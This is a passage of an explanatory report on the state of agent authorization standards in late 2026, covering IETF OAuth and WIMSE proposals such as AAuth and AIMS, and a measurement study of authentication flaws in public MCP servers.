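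In July the group spent part of two sessions in Vienna on agents. The IETF (2026) lists presentations on use cases, delayed token responses and how to cluster the group's work. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the group then held online meetings in September, with more scheduled for October, to examine whether OAuth's long-standing assumptions still hold. The 14 September meeting was about signed requests. Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal doesn't mean accepting it.

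The next full meeting, IETF 127, ran from 14 to 20 November in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups met jointly and discussed what an OAuth client identifier names. The identifier could refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, and OAuth's engineers haven't always been precise about which. This is close to what Hardt objects to, so OAuth's maintainers now take at least part of his complaint seriously. Another session, AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do with delegated authority.

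Flanagan worries that better identification may expose the people behind the agents. Services could link a person's activities through identifiers that engineers added to establish trust, and an agent's stated purpose may reveal a medical condition or a job search that a list of visited websites would not. She points out that a server can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Her concern applies both to extending OAuth and to replacing it, because AIMS, AAuth and Missions all attach more information to a request than a plain OAuth token does.

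The WIMSE working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, now called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which makes the case for reusing existing standards. Hardt's AAuth is still an individual draft at the IETF. Flanagan calls AAuth an input to the OpenID Foundation's work, which commits the foundation to very little, and it may keep some of Hardt's ideas without adopting the protocol.

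Meanwhile, the OAuth group continues to make small additions to OAuth. On 3 December, Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked whether the group should adopt a setting that lets an authorization server announce that it requires DPoP, OAuth's existing form of proof of possession.

The main proposals stood as follows in early December:

| Standing | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Published IETF standards | Token Exchange, Resource Indicators, Rich Authorization Requests, Protected Resource Metadata, DPoP, GNAP |
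| Steering group has approved it | OAuth Identity Chaining |
| OAuth group drafts | Client ID Metadata Documents, ID-JAG, Transaction Tokens, OAuth 2.1, the update to the security guidance |
| WIMSE group draft | AIMS |
| Individual drafts | Hardt's AAuth, Rosenberg and White's AAuth, Workload Authorization Grant, Missions, Niyikiza's attenuating tokens, signed requests, Transaction Authorization Challenge, the integration framework |
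| Work outside the IETF | AuthZEN's Authorization API (finished), COAZ (draft), MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization (stable extension) |

Nearly every proposal designed specifically for agents is an individual draft. AIMS is the main exception at the IETF, and it mostly explains how to use existing standards.

### What tool servers do in practice

A standard's status is weak evidence of whether anyone follows it. *Agent authorization, on the record* (Brennenstuhl) presents letsauth, an independent lab that compares 39 public MCP servers with 23 requirements from the July 2026 rules. A scanner reads each server's public metadata, and every entry includes a date and a method. As of 3 November, the lab had observations for 611 of the 897 pairs of server and requirement, and the other 286 (32%) were unknown.

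The data are too incomplete to show how widely servers support the newest rules. The atlas's overview gives no totals for individual rules, and any total could be far off because a third of the entries are missing. A scan of servers also can't check some of the July rules. The client must compare issuers and keep each authorization server's credentials separate, so a scan can at most show whether an authorization server advertises that it identifies itself in its responses.

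Metadata also records what a server advertises, which may differ from what it enforces. The best evidence of what servers enforce is a larger study from May 2026, before the July revision. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidates, then contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone call their tools without authentication, 29.00% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

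Most of the open servers in the sample were tests or demonstrations, but one was an internal customer-records server with no authentication. Anyone who found it could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers with their own accounts, and found at least one flaw in every one:

| Flaw | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|
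| Lets an anonymous client register any redirect address | 114 |
| Accepts a request without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user where the reply will go | 72 |
| Accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| Requires PKCE from its own clients but omits it with an outside service | 12 |
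| Lets a client redeem the same authorization code twice | 6 |

The finding that every server had flaws sounds worse than it is, because the sample contains only servers that offer Dynamic Client Registration and was bound to include many registration flaws. It also leaves out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may well be better protected. The weak PKCE on 81 servers is harder to dismiss, because MCP has required PKCE since its first authorization rules.

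### Two readings of slow adoption

On one view, OAuth has too many rules for ordinary developers to follow. The problem predates MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. They think many MCP developers built only what was needed to connect and left out checks such as PKCE enforcement. Additions to OAuth also take years to reach products. FusionAuth, which sells identity software, announced support for token exchange in its version 1.70 in autumn 2026, more than six years after the IETF published the standard. If developers can't keep up with the existing rules, adding more extensions will do little to help.

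AAuth would remove some opportunities for error, since a server without authorization codes can't send one to the wrong address, accept one without PKCE or redeem one twice.

However, Zhou and colleagues put much of the blame on how fast MCP's rules changed. AAuth is changing even faster, with eleven revisions to MCP's four, so developers who struggled with MCP's changes might do no better with AAuth.

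A new protocol wouldn't stop developers from skipping checks. A server that accepts requests without PKCE works for honest clients, so its developer may never notice the mistake. The same would be true of an AAuth server that read an agent's token but didn't verify the signature on the request.

Efforts to replace OAuth also have a discouraging precedent in GNAP, which grew out of a 2020 IETF session on a new protocol that would go beyond OAuth, with permissions as narrow as a single transaction and less dependence on a browser. GNAP was already a standard when MCP's maintainers needed an authorization system in March 2025, but they chose OAuth. Switching has since become harder. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated builds download the kits repeatedly,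 so this figure overstates the number of developers, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed AAuth's handful of deployments.

For the near future, the second reading looks stronger. The most common flaw in the study could be fixed within OAuth by replacing open registration with metadata documents, as Parecki recommends. Weak PKCE could also be fixed without replacing OAuth, by having servers refuse requests that use it.

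The first reading is more persuasive for servers that don't use OAuth, which make up nearly 70% of those Zhou and colleagues found. Some of the 2,312 that rely on fixed tokens or API keys might adopt AAuth's identity-based mode without ever adding OAuth's consent screens and redirects, so AAuth wouldn't have to displace OAuth there.

### Results that would favor each side

Repeating the May study on servers that follow the July 2026 rules would be a good start. If flaws became much rarer as servers moved to metadata documents and standard software libraries enforced PKCE by default, the case for extending OAuth would be considerably stronger. If servers adopted the new documents but still accepted requests without PKCE, that would suggest developers follow only the rules they need in order to connect. A fair comparison would then test AAuth in the same way, on servers built by people who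 did not help design it. If those developers skipped clearly fewer of the required checks, Hardt would have strong evidence.

Adoption would also strengthen the case for extending OAuth if several unrelated vendors shipped the same few additions and their products worked together without custom code. The case would be weaker if each vendor picked a different set, because an agent would then need separate code for each server, as it did before MCP. For AAuth, a handful of companies using it to exchange real customer data, having never dealt with one another before, would be stronger evidence than dozens of demonstrations by its supporters.
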